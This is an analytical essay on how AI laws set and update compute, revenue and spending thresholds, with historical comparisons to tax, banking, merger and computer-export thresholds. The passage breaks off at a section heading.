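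In February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, though tens of models were expected to cross it in the coming months. Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act on May 29 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August, but by early December there was still no sign that it had used its power to change the threshold.

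The delay has kept more models under the rule than France and Germany wanted, but it may have prevented a mistake. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They said compute thresholds would become ineffective if developers got large gains from additional training that used little compute on existing base models, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. If the Commission had followed their advice, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below the new threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. They acknowledged that they would probably have given different recommendations a year earlier.

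### California's annual assessment

SB 53 gives no official the power to change its threshold, but it requires California's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to send the legislature its recommendations. The department must consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, and whether "large frontier developer" still describes well-resourced companies. It must also weigh how early a developer can tell that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

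This resembles the advice of Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047. They urged policymakers to plan for replacing a metric altogether as well as for updating its value. The California department can recommend such a replacement, whereas the federal official could only raise the number.

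| | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the change | Under Secretary of Commerce | European Commission, subject to veto | Legislature, on the department's advice |
| Direction | Up only | Up or down | Up or down |
| Timetable | Review at least every two years | None | Assessment every year |
| What can change | Compute, revenue and spending figures | Compute figure; added benchmarks and indicators | The whole definition |

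### Whether officials should be able to lower the number

A start-up planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations could be sure that no regulation would bring it under the FRONTIER Act. Only Congress could do that, by a public vote. This is the main argument for a raise-only power, which closes off one route for scope creep and also gives companies less to challenge in court.

Critics want a way to lower the threshold, and some have proposed the reverse of the bill, a power to lower it but not raise it. Their case has grown stronger since Anthropic's disclosure. If a dangerous model fell below the threshold, states could not easily cover it while Congress deliberated, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties of this kind.

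Erben and colleagues warn that lowering a threshold could cover many older models that nobody considers dangerous, unless the rule also excludes models developed before a certain date. They would lower it only as a last resort, after using other tools. The AI Act provides one such tool, the power to designate individual models. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by its training compute alone.

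The final version of SB 1047 offered a compromise. From 2027, a state agency could have raised or lowered the compute threshold, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million cost floor, as *Legal Considerations* notes. However, a dangerous model might cost $30 million, which would put it below the floor. A floor based on the developer's revenue or spending would cover that model if a large company trained it, while still exempting a start-up.

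The FRONTIER Act already has floors of this kind for its heavier duties, so a lower compute threshold would not by itself force small firms to pay for audits. They would face only the basic transparency and reporting duties. A raise-only rule makes sense for the revenue and spending amounts, because inflation and industry growth steadily erode them. It is harder to defend for compute, where the right number may fall. Congress could let officials lower the compute threshold only after published tests show a dangerous ability in a model below it, and could set a minimum for the threshold.

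### Testing abilities instead of compute

A capability test avoids having to guess how much compute a dangerous ability requires. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 included one, the performance test described earlier, whose standard was a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. But no such model existed when the California Senate passed that version. The most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations*. Developers would have had to estimate how a hypothetical model would have scored on common benchmarks, then compare their own model with the estimate.

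An agency could have made this workable by publishing an equivalent compute figure for each year. However, *Legal Considerations* warns that companies could challenge those figures in court unless the statute had clearly authorised the agency to set them. Even a clear power to update compute figures might not let the agency switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough.

Capability tests also come late, because they require a trained model. A law can use them to determine whether a company may release the model, but not whether the company should secure it during training. The law can use compute to trigger the early duties and tests to trigger the later ones.

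Broader criteria can also widen a rule for reasons that have little to do with danger. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model, it considers seven criteria, including benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. A popular model of modest ability could score highly on the last. The Commission does not seem to be prioritizing further work on the criteria. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that put them among the tasks to set aside in 2026.

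### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that the suggested yardstick, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester takes a text of N tokens and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

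loss = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln p over all tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms and data. Two models with the same perplexity would fall on the same side of the threshold, even if one took a tenth of the compute to train. The measure is also absolute, so a model's score stays the same when a rival trains a larger one.

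Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He objected, as described earlier, that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He also thought the measure was easy to game and expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity might then slow one kind of progress and speed up another that perplexity does not measure.

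OpenAI proposed perplexity for pacing the strongest models, which is a different task from deciding which firms a law covers. Perplexity depends on the text and on how each model splits it into tokens, so a regulator would need a common test using text that no developer had trained on, and every firm near the threshold would have to take it. With a compute threshold, a small firm can usually show that it is exempt by multiplying six by its model's parameter count and the number of training tokens.

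## How fixed thresholds aged in tax, banking and export law

Lawmakers have often written a fixed number into a law and later found that it covered far more people than they had planned. In tax and banking law, the main cause is inflation, which works slowly. The closest precedent for a compute threshold is a 1990s US limit on computer exports, because ordinary machines reached it within a few years.

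### The alternative minimum tax

In January 1969, Treasury Secretary Joseph Barr told Congress that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax for 1967. They were about 1% of taxpayers with incomes that high. As Brookings (2002) recounts, members of Congress received more letters that year about these 155 people than about the Vietnam War. Congress responded with a minimum tax, which later became the alternative minimum tax (AMT).

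Under the alternative minimum tax (AMT), a household works out its tax twice, once by the ordinary rules and once by a second set with fewer deductions and a large exemption. It pays the higher amount. Congress indexed the ordinary tax brackets to inflation but left the AMT exemption fixed.

Suppose, in simplified figures, that a household earns $100,000 and owes $20,000 in ordinary tax. The AMT takes 26% of everything above $45,000, or $14,300, which is less than the ordinary tax, so the household doesn't owe it. If prices and the household's income both double, its ordinary tax also doubles, to $40,000. The AMT rises to 26% of $155,000, or $40,300. The household is no richer than before, but it now owes the AMT.

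The alternative minimum tax (AMT) affected only about 132,000 taxpayers in 1990, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals* (2001). The Tax Foundation put the share at roughly 3% of taxpayers in 2005 and warned that it would reach nearly 20%, some 30 million people, by 2010 if Congress did nothing. The Tax Policy Center's *The Individual Alternative Minimum Tax* (2009) attributes the growth both to inflation and to George W. Bush's tax cuts, which lowered many households' ordinary tax until it fell below the AMT.

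Congress prevented the jump to 30 million with temporary fixes year after year. It did not permanently index the exemption until an act of 2012, 43 years after the first minimum tax.

### The $10,000 cash report

American banks have to send the government a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a separate law forbids customers to split a deposit to avoid this. The Treasury set the figure in 1972. At that time $10,000 was more than a typical household earned in a year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*

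The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 9 million of these reports for 1992 in *Money Laundering* (1993), more than half of them for $20,000 or less. By 2006 the yearly total had passed 15 million, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008). In December 2024, GAO calculated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Adjusting for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

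At least nine in ten of the recent reports concern sums below the 1972 threshold, adjusted for inflation. GAO also found that law enforcement used only a small portion of the reports, and it recommended ways to reduce the number of unused reports, such as raising the threshold.

Cash transactions cluster just above the reporting threshold, so the number of reports depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In 2020, GAO cited a Treasury analysis which found that doubling it would have removed 65% of the reports in 2018. Large AI models are more spread out. In Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026, raising the compute threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, removes about 69% of the models. A twofold error in a compute threshold therefore does less damage than the same error in a cash threshold.

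In a 1994 follow-up, also called *Money Laundering*, GAO found that 30% to 40% of the reports covered routine deposits by large businesses. The Treasury had allowed banks to exempt some of these customers from reporting, but most banks were reluctant to do so because they found the procedures confusing and worried about liability.

### Taxes on Social Security benefits

Until 1984, retirees paid no federal income tax on their Social Security benefits. A 1983 law made part of the benefits taxable for single people with incomes above $25,000 and couples with incomes above $32,000. Fewer than 10% of beneficiaries owed the tax in its first year, according to the Social Security Administration's *Income Taxes on Social Security Benefits*. By 2014, the tax affected 49% of beneficiaries, or 25.5 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016).

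In 1993 Congress left those limits unchanged and added a second tier, under which up to 85% of benefits became taxable for single people above $34,000 and couples above $44,000. The Tax Policy Center's *Taxable Social Security Benefits* notes that Congress did not index the new limits either. *Social Security Tax Rule Frozen Since 1984* (Terzo, 2026) reported that the limits for single people were still the original ones in May 2026.

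The tax on Social Security benefits raised $51.8 billion in 2016, all of it for the Social Security and Medicare trust funds. Indexing the limits would mean replacing the lost revenue or letting the funds run out sooner. *Taxing Social Security Benefits Is Sound Policy*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, also defends the tax on its merits, arguing that it falls mainly on people with higher incomes and that about half of beneficiaries still pay nothing. When a fixed threshold covers more people over time, the broader rule can gain supporters who would have had trouble passing it at the start.

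### Thresholds that legislators indexed

Since 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice first. The threshold stayed at a deal value of $15 million for 24 years, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Amendments passed in December 2000 raised it to $50 million. Consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1976, so the increase slightly more than made up for inflation. The amendments also tied the threshold to gross national product, a measure of the size of the economy.

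Since then nobody has had to campaign for an increase. The threshold rose from $119.5 million to $126.4 million in 2025, according to Foley & Lardner (2025), and the FTC counted 2,006 reported deals in that fiscal year. The formula can also lower the threshold. It did so in 2021, from $94 million to $92 million, after the pandemic had shrunk the economy, as the National Law Review reported.

The choice of index matters, though. The merger threshold is tied to the size of the whole economy, and from 2001 to 2025 it grew about 2.5-fold while consumer prices rose by roughly 80%. Larger deals therefore became exempt over time, even after adjusting for inflation. A compute threshold set relative to the frontier similarly exempts AI developers using more and more compute, but its exemption grows much faster.

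The merger law also allows a nearly controlled comparison of indexed and fixed amounts, because the same agencies applied both to the same companies under the same statute. Congress indexed the thresholds but not the filing fees, and in 2021 the National Law Review observed that the fees had not changed in over a decade. Congress later revised the fees in a spending act for 2023.

Bank regulators have recently copied the idea. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted a rule called *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, which corrects many of its thresholds for past inflation and adjusts them by formula from 2026. They will move every two years, or sooner if prices have risen by more than 8%. They include the bank sizes that trigger an independent yearly audit. According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, those had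 been in place for more than 30 years and had come to cover smaller banks than the audit rule was meant for.

### Export limits on fast computers

From the early 1990s the US Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers needed a licence to export any machine above a set threshold, so that hostile countries could not easily buy supercomputers for designing weapons. The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

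From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The table shows the limits for tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Announced or adopted | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
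| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The 1996 increase reduced the number of licences, as the industry wanted, from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). But exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that in 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence.

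Congress reacted that November with a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sent any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Several departments then had ten days to object. The president could raise the threshold, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security.

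Ordinary computers soon reached 2,000 MTOPS. By October 1999, single chips from Motorola and AMD were rated above that level, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for export to tier 3 countries. Only 141 of them (3.4%) needed a licence, and officials reviewed the rest and approved them without one.

At the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (July 1999), Podesta said that by that autumn anyone could buy a laptop above 2,000 MTOPS by mail order for a few thousand dollars. Daley showed reporters a PlayStation games console that the old limits would have covered. Podesta estimated that nearly $4 billion in sales over four years was at risk. According to RFE/RL, 79 members of Congress had already written to President Bill Clinton to ask for looser rules.

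The higher limit for civilian buyers took effect at once, but the notification figure and the military limit could not rise until the 180 days had passed, so both stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until early 2000. Clinton (1999), in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, asked Congress to shorten the wait to one month. The next increase of the notification figure, announced in February 2000, took effect on August 14. Sixteen days later the administration told Congress about another increase. Congress cut the wait to 60 days that October.

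The FRONTIER Act's delay for threshold increases is also 180 days. Congress gave up on that period for computers in less than three years.

### The argument over automatic indexing

At the July 1999 briefing, a reporter asked whether the government could tie the limits to the fastest computer in America, which would have been a frontier-relative threshold, or to what was widely available. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre replied that the national security agencies had argued against any automatic index and wanted people to judge every six months what each advance meant for security. He added that buyers would soon be able to combine very fast chips into powerful machines, a problem officials had not yet solved.

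That is a sensible argument for human review, but the reviews were poor. GAO found that the president's 1999 report omitted the required national security assessment and instead discussed the health of the computer industry. It found similar gaps in 2000, 2002 and 2006.

The worst case was the jump to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration justified it by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies. When GAO checked with the companies in May, only one, Unisys, was making such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). Officials had taken the prediction from the industry without testing it independently.

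The increase may still have been right. The State Department answered that foreign countries could link many small computers, whatever the limit on a single machine. GAO's own *Export Controls* (2000) had reported that clusters built from uncontrolled parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. However, an October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance machine. Congress had required the reports so that officials would settle questions like this before they raised the limit.

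### When the unit of measurement wears out

The US government changed the export-control threshold for computers many times before it stopped measuring it in MTOPS. Researchers at Stanford concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor measure for export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, dropped it for computers eleven years later.

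The MTOPS formula included "short word length" operations, low-precision calculations that cheap chips had become able to do quickly for sound and video. This overstated some computers' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. California's count of training operations has a similar weakness because it ignores precision.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations with numbers of at least 64 bits:

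adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind found in high-end supercomputers, and 0.3 for other processors. Drafters could not copy this for AI, because developers train models almost entirely with shorter numbers, but they could weight each operation by the bit length of the numbers it uses.

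The 2006 rule also dealt with some forgotten figures. One exemption still referred to computers of 500 MTOPS or less, because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the main limit. Another limit, for countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s. The Bureau kept that limit and converted it to the new unit. A compute rule can avoid outdated figures like these if it states its threshold once and refers to it everywhere else.

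The system is still in use. In 2023 the Bureau raised the main limit from 29 to 70 trillion weighted operations per second (*Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*, 2023). It expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the increase only kept pace with new machines. The law of 1997 still required it to report to Congress and wait 60 days.

### Why some thresholds changed and others did not

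| Threshold | Government revenue at stake | Who bore the cost | Who could change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax | Large | Millions of households, all at once | Congress | Yearly fixes, then an index in 2012 |
| Tax on Social Security benefits | $51.8 billion in 2016 | Retirees, a few more each year | Congress | Same limits in May 2026 |
| Cash reports | None | Banks and their customers | Treasury | Same threshold in December 2024 |
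| Merger notices | Filing fees | Companies that buy and sell businesses | Congress | Raised and indexed after 24 years |
| Computer exports | None | Computer manufacturers | President, after a wait | Seven increases from 1994 to 2002 |

Revenue explains only part of the pattern, because the alternative minimum tax (AMT) and the tax on Social Security benefits both raised a lot of money, yet Congress fixed only the AMT. This is probably because the AMT would have hit people more suddenly. Without a fix, it would have reached tens of millions of new households within a few years, and they would have known whom to blame. The Social Security limits affect a few more retirees each year, and most of those newly affected owe little at first.

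The cash reports are the most worrying precedent for compute rules. No revenue depended on the threshold, and the Treasury could have raised it without a vote in Congress, yet it left the threshold unchanged for more than 50 years. Each report costs a bank only a little, while investigators get the information free and have little reason to give any of it up. A regulator that collects reports on training runs would be in much the same position. A power to raise the threshold, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, is therefore weak protection on its own. The bill's compulsory reviews every two years, with published reasons, offer more protection. The record of the export reports suggests that someone outside the agency should also check those reasons.

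Computer makers won higher export limits because they were large, well organised and losing sales. AI companies are at least as well organised, but their interests may differ from one another. Every higher export limit helped the biggest computer manufacturers, whereas a higher compute threshold would mainly help the firms just above the old one. The leading AI companies might not lobby hard for a change that exempted their smaller rivals while they remained covered. Start-ups would have to make the case themselves, perhaps with allies such as David Sacks.

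### How compute differs from money

Between 1972 and 2023, inflation reduced the real value of the $10,000 threshold by a factor of 7.3, or about 4% a year. At the rate of improvement in chips that Kumar and Manning use, 1.65-fold a year, a compute threshold loses as much in four years:

ln 7.3 ÷ ln 1.65 ≈ 4.0

An index designed to track inflation can't keep up with the falling cost of computing. With inflation at 3%, a compute threshold tied to consumer prices would rise by 3% a year, while the cost of reaching it would fall by about 37%. If the FDIC's 8% trigger measured the price of computing, it would be met about every eight weeks. Even the two-year reviews in the FRONTIER Act would each have to account for a 2.7-fold change. The export limits are a better guide to how fast a compute threshold would need to rise. They rose almost a thousandfold in eight years, or about 2.4-fold a year,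 although part of that was a deliberate loosening after the Cold War.

In another respect, compute rules are less exposed than the export limits were. MTOPS measured the speed of one machine, so a laptop could exceed the limit. A training threshold counts all the operations in a run, which keeps hobbyists far below it.

Officials also raised the export limits because they could not stop foreigners from buying a product that shops sold by the million. But a state can make an AI company provide a safety plan no matter how common the chips become, so wide availability is a weaker reason to raise a compute threshold than it was to raise an export limit.

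When Congress indexes a dollar threshold to inflation, it restores the original rule, because $72,880 in 2023 bought about what $10,000 bought in 1972. The biggest difference with a compute threshold is that regulators could raise it to restore the original cost of a covered training run or lower it to restore the original abilities of the covered models.

American officials faced the same choice with computers and based their limits on cost and availability. They knew that this did not reduce the danger. Hamre told reporters that engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, and he thought a slower machine would just take longer to solve the same problem. The president's 1999 report concluded that no limit was low enough to exclude every significant military use.

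The dollar figures in compute rules are simpler to keep current, and the older remedies suit them well. If prices rise by 4% a year, California's $500 million revenue test will be worth about $340 million in today's money after ten years. One clause could tie the test to a price index, as the FDIC has done with its thresholds.

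## Exemptions for small developers in AI laws

Many compute rules pair the compute threshold with a dollar threshold, so that a small firm can train a large model without taking on every duty. Some legislators have based the dollar threshold on the developer's revenue, and others on the cost of a training run or on total spending on AI. The choice of measure can matter more than the amount, because a laboratory can spend billions of dollars before it has any revenue.

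### What each test measures

California's SB 53 bases its exemption for smaller developers on revenue. Every developer that passes 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. Companies already calculate their revenue, and it is a fair guide to whether they can pay for lawyers and safety staff, though it doesn't reliably show how much AI work they do.

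The vetoed SB 1047 instead used a cost test, with a floor of $100 million for the training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that legislators added this test because critics expected cheaper computing to extend the bill well beyond frontier models. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had a $100 million cost test.

A cost test works like a compute threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper:

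smallest covered run = $100 million ÷ price of one operation

At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 operations, the cost test exempts no developer above the compute threshold. But if chips improve 1.65-fold a year and rental prices hold steady, 10^26 operations will cost less than $100 million after about eight months. From then on, the cost test alone determines who is covered, and after 2.8 years in total it exempts any run below about 2.9 × 10^26 operations. The exemption grows without any official action, which is an advantage over the thresholds that agencies forgot to raise, but it keeps growing even if the cheaper models become dangerous. Drafters also have to specify whose prices count, because a company with its own data centres may pay less per operation than one that rents.

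A spending test can count failed experiments and smaller models as well as the largest training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending would cover a new laboratory before it had spent the money.

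### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act defines its tiers by a combination of compute, revenue and spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The table lists the Act's tiers as introduced in July 2026. Each tier also carries the duties in the rows above it.

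| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model when releasing it; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Department of Commerce; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
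| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while a very large developer's verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the auditor to a professor who glances at an essay to see that it is complete, and the verifier to one who judges its arguments.

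Even a developer in the lowest tier could owe up to $1 million per violation for breaking the reporting rules, and each day counts as a new violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer.

The bill counts an expense when the company pays or incurs it, so a developer can't lower its total by spreading a purchase over several years' accounts. Its definition of AI spending extends beyond frontier models, so a bank's spending on fraud-detection software would seem to count towards the $1 billion, but only if the bank had also trained a model above 10^26 operations.

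### Three invented firms

In this example, a laboratory, a start-up and a carmaker have each trained one frontier model. The laboratory has rich investors and no product, and uses its model only for its own research. The carmaker has a small AI unit. Training is again assumed to cost $140 million per 10^26 operations.

| | Laboratory | Start-up | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
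| Cost of the training run | $1.4 billion | $170 million | $170 million |
| Revenue over 36 months | None | $30 million | $120 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | $12 billion | $300 million | $400 million |

If each firm's revenue and spending are spread evenly over the three years, and the carmaker earns almost nothing from AI itself, the rules would treat the firms as follows.

| Rule or proposal | Laboratory | Start-up | Carmaker |
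|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California SB 53 | Basic duties | Basic duties | Basic and heavier duties |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Exempt | Exempt | Basic and heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Basic duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

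The Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, applied to developers above 10^26 operations only if they had more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The state laws have no revenue minimum for their basic duties. The draft's heavier duties, which included hiring a licensed verifier, began at $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These thresholds misdirected oversight, because a laboratory with no more than $50 million in revenue could spend $12 billion on frontier AI and have no duties under the draft, while a carmaker with a $400 million AI unit faced the most intensive oversight.

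Critics noticed the gap for laboratories without revenue, and the sponsors removed the $50 million floor from the lowest tier when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. They also added the spending tests and reserved licensed verification for the new top tier, which made the carmaker's duties much lighter.

The laboratory gained less oversight than this suggests. It must publish a report only when it makes a model available for outsiders to use, which it never does. Even if it did, the only risk assessments it would have to report are those conducted under a safety framework, which only large developers must have. The bill also requires regular reports on internal use only from large developers. In practice, the laboratory would have to report critical safety incidents and little else.

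A developer that spends heavily but has little revenue stays out of the heavier tiers because they require both revenue and spending. King calls this a loophole in the top tier, but the large tier has it too. Few companies could spend $1 billion on AI in three years while taking in less than $50 million, and most of those would be laboratories without a product. The large tier's revenue condition therefore mainly exempts the firms the sponsors were trying to reach. Low revenue is also a weak reason to exempt them, since a laboratory with billions to spend on training can afford an audit.

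King proposes placing a developer in the top tier if it meets either the revenue test or the spending test. This would cover the laboratory, but also the carmaker, whose $120 billion in revenue comes almost entirely from cars. Congress could exclude the carmaker by using the spending test alone. It could also keep both tests as alternatives but count only revenue from AI, as Anthropic's framework does. That would still cover a company that earns a lot from AI while spending relatively little on it.

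The sponsors may still change these provisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that they are rewriting the bill, and that Trahan released a new summary on November 19 without the full text. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under the new summary, states could also keep laws more protective than the federal one. Under the July text, the start-up could be fairly confident that no state would add its own audit requirement. If the change is kept, a federal exemption will no longer give the start-up that assurance.

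### The case for regulating companies

Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should cover large AI companies as such, with duties that apply to everything those companies do that could be dangerous. This goes further than adding a dollar test to a compute threshold. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

Supporters of a company test argue partly that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. A company test would cover such a model because of who made it. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26, which makes this argument considerably stronger.

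Training compute is likely to become harder to define. Suppose a company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor that stays below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the duties attached to the first model also apply to the successor, and how much that depends on human researchers' contributions. They would face similar questions about failed runs and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If states answered these questions differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

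Other dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a powerful algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A company might own one model that can act skilfully on its own but lacks secret knowledge of pathogens, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pose little danger until someone connected them.

For these reasons, Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later. Regulators can therefore approve drugs one at a time, but they have to supervise banks continuously.

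This would also change how companies report. A law that requires a report on every new model has to define "new", which is difficult because developers constantly modify and combine existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies instead disclose at regular intervals any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, with extra reports before especially risky decisions.

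The FRONTIER Act is a compromise between the two approaches. A company's size determines which duties it has, but the required safety framework only has to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A very large developer could therefore leave a capable model out of its framework if the model falls below that threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also claim that a company test would need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is probably right, although a fixed $1 billion spending threshold would cover more firms as the industry grows. A company could try to avoid the test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

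### When a small firm has a dangerous model

The main objection to all these exemptions is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's finances. A pathogen is just as deadly if a ten-person start-up trained the model that helped someone make it. On the earlier estimates, an ability that costs $140 million to train today could cost about $2 million in three years, which is one five-hundredth of the spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test.

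They concede that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, but argue that the rules would still be necessary because the largest developers will face new kinds of risk first. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. A second set of company rules might work while only a few firms develop such models. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close international cooperation. They are most confident about making critical infrastructure more resilient to attack, which would help no matter who trained the model.

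King would keep the compute threshold and let officials lower it. A model would also count as frontier if it scored high enough on any one of several benchmarks that the Department of Commerce chose as signs of catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such tests give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new duties. Government or independent testers could reduce that problem, but they would need access to models from firms that the law doesn't yet cover.

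The two sides disagree less about the expensive duties than about the cheap ones. Yearly audits and continuing verification make most sense at large companies, where unfamiliar risks are likely to appear first, and they could ruin a start-up. Reporting an incident costs a small firm little, and an emergency order costs it nothing until its model becomes an imminent danger, so the case for exempting anyone from either is much weaker. The FRONTIER Act sets no revenue or spending test for these two measures, but it limits them to models above 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Commerce therefore could not use the bill's emergency power to stop a start-up from releasing a $2 million model below that threshold, even if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

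## How small-entity exemptions fared in finance and data protection

Legislators exempted small organisations from accounting, banking and privacy rules long before they wrote revenue and spending tiers into AI bills. Some of these exemptions have spared small firms compliance costs for years. An exemption in EU privacy law has so many exceptions that hardly any employer can use it fully. In the US, Congress widened a banking exemption until it covered banks large enough to start a panic.

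| Exemption | Original limit | Later changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of internal controls, US public companies | $75 million in shares held by outsiders | Permanent since 2010; regulator proposed $2 billion in 2026 | Works, but some firms stay small to keep it |
| California privacy law | $25 million in revenue, or data on 50,000 people, households or devices | 100,000 people or households; revenue limit indexed | Works better since the changes |
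| Record-keeping under EU privacy law | 250 employees | 1,000 employees, awaiting final adoption | Existed mostly on paper |
| Stricter standards for large US banks | $50 billion in assets | $250 billion, with discretion above $100 billion | Let in risk, though how much is disputed |

### Bunching below a threshold

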